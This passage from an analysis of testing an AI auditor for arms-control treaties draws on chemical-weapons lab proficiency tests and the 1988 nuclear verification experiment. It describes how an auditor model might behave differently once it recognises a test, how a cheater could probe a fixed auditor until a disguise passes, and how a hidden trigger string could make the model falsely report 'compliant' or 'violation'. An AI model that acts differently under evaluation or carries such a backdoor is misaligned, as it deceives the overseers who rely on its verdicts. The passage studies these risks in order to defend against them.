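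But by the formula above, three tests without a false positive rule out only false alarm rates above 63% per test. The OPCW also relies partly on the quality of the evidence, and asks laboratories to base an identification on at least two different techniques where possible. Chemists understand why these techniques work. There is no comparable theory for an AI auditor's verdicts, so the parties would need far more test cases.

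The comparison is also imperfect because a chemical has the same structure in a test as in an inspection, whereas nobody can list every form a hidden training job might take. S&TR (2003), the magazine of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, describes test samples made deliberately difficult with extra chemicals that complicate the analysis. But an inspected party could adapt to the auditor's methods, which chemicals cannot do.

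### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988, after years of dispute over Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit, the United States and the Soviet Union tested their measuring methods on each other's nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

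Both sides used instruments at the site as well as seismic stations. The American on-site method, called CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the explosive force. Analysts could compare this result with the seismic estimates. In 1990, the two countries signed new verification rules that included both methods, and the 1974 treaty came into force that December.

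An AI treaty could begin with a similar exchange. Each party could choose one of its own past training runs, disclose what it did in that run, and let the other side watch the auditor examine the records in the sealed facility. This would expose practical problems that artificial cases might not, such as missing libraries or log formats that the harness cannot read. Engineers on both sides would also gain experience working together.

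It could not replace the blind trial, since two cases with no false alarms rule out only false-alarm rates above 78%. The 1988 experiment could achieve more with two explosions because it measured a physical quantity by independent methods whose errors scientists could study. Neither country was trying to hide its explosion, so the experiment did not test how well the methods would detect a concealed one.

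### Planted cases that differ from real ones

Planted violations may be easier to find than real ones, as the artificial bugs were in Mahmud's comparison. The parties should therefore carry out some violations in full. A team could run a small forbidden training job, disguise it in the code and the declaration, and submit the resulting logs. Its members could earn a bonus for each violation the auditor misses.

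The parties can also check the planted cases for accidental clues. Before the trial, they could give a separate model some discarded planted cases and some natural code, and see whether it can distinguish them without knowing the rule. If it succeeds more often than chance, the planted cases probably share a telltale feature, such as unusually tidy comments, and their writers should revise them.

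### Test material in the training data

A model can do well on a published test because it saw the answers in training. An audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that developers had widely used to compare models' coding ability.

Writing the cases after the parties have fixed the model prevents this only if the material is new. If a case is based on a public project, the model might find the violation by noticing a difference from the version in its training data. For at least part of the trial, the parties should use code that has never been public. They should also retire every case once its answer is known.

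### Flawed answer keys

OpenAI also audited the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. In at least 59.4% of these, the automatic tests rejected correct solutions. So at least 16% of the whole set, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests.

Much lower error rates in the answer key could still ruin a treaty trial. Suppose one in 500 cases labelled clean contained an accidental violation. A trial of 2,995 such cases would then include about six violations, and an auditor that correctly flagged even one would fail if the trial allowed no false alarms. The answer key therefore has to be more accurate than the auditor being tested.

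Both sides should therefore check every answer in step 6, as the OPCW's organisers check their samples before grading. They could find likely mistakes by automatically comparing each case's declaration, code and logs, much as BenchGuard does for benchmarks. If they cannot agree on a case, they should remove it before they see the verdicts and report how many they removed, since a party could otherwise dispute every case it expected to go badly.

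### Models that recognise a test

An AI auditor might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It could search more thoroughly or give the answer the examiners seem to want. Unusually small repositories, invented company names or violations in half the cases could each reveal the test.

Chemical weapons laboratories have a milder form of this problem. According to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a report from Lawrence Livermore, laboratories in OPCW tests receive one container labelled as the sample and another labelled as a blank. In a real case, a laboratory would receive the authentic sample, a control and a blank without being told which is which. Livermore therefore practised reporting its results under those conditions.

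A treaty body could mix planted cases into real audits as controls. The OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (1998) stated that a laboratory could lose its status for a false positive or a miss on the control samples that accompany authentic ones. If one audit in ten were a control, 1,000 audits a year would give 100 results to compare with those of the trial. A much lower detection rate on the controls than in the trial would suggest that the model had recognised the trial as a test, or that the trial's cases had been too easy.

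The body would have to record a hash of each control beforehand so it could prove that a "violation" verdict concerned a planted case and not a real developer. The method would still fail if the model could tell controls from real audits.

### Updates and practice

A new model version or new instructions can change how often the auditor makes mistakes. Dong nearly halved one auditor's false alarms just by rewording the task. Any change to the recorded package should therefore void the earlier result until the parties have run another trial. To avoid long gaps without a tested auditor, they could prepare extra cases and keep them sealed for the next version.

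Keeping the auditor unchanged does not keep its error rates the same, because developers will adopt new libraries, chips and training methods. The OPCW normally requires designated laboratories to take a test every calendar year, even if nothing about them has changed. Japan's laboratory fell from an A in 2023 to a C in 2024, then received another C and a B in the two tests of 2025.

If the auditor is fixed, a cheater also has time to practise against it. An inspected party with its own copy can try one disguise after another until the auditor returns "compliant". If the auditor had an independent 95% chance of detecting each disguise, a party that tried 60 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The parties could reduce this risk by keeping the only copy of the final model in the sealed facility and limiting the number of audits. They can't keep the only copy there if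 the model's weights are public, and a secret model is harder for both sides to inspect.

### Hidden triggers

Someone who trained or tampered with the model could have taught it to return "compliant" whenever it sees a particular pattern, such as a certain string of characters in a file. On all other inputs, the model would behave like an honest and competent auditor, so it would earn the same score in the trial as a model without the trigger.

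More test cases would hardly help. If the trigger is a random string of 32 hexadecimal characters, it is one of about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so the chance that it appears by accident in a few thousand cases is negligible. But someone who knows the string can add it to a file in a second, and it would not look suspicious, because codebases are full of hashes and version numbers like it. The confidence intervals above assume that real cases resemble the trial's cases, so they don't apply to a file that contains the trigger.

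A trigger could also produce a false accusation. The relying party might have trained the model to return "violation" when the input contains a feature that is common in its rival's software but absent from the trial.

To make such an attack harder, the parties could choose at random among several models that neither of them built, or have a program remove comments and rename variables before the auditor reads the code. Those edits would remove a trigger in a comment but not one in the program's structure. They might also remove information that an honest auditor needs, so the parties would have to include them in the trial. The parties could also require a second model under separate control to agree, or accept a reported violation only when a conventional program reproduces it. Requiring reproduction protects against false accusations, but not against a trigger that stops the auditor from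 reporting a real violation.
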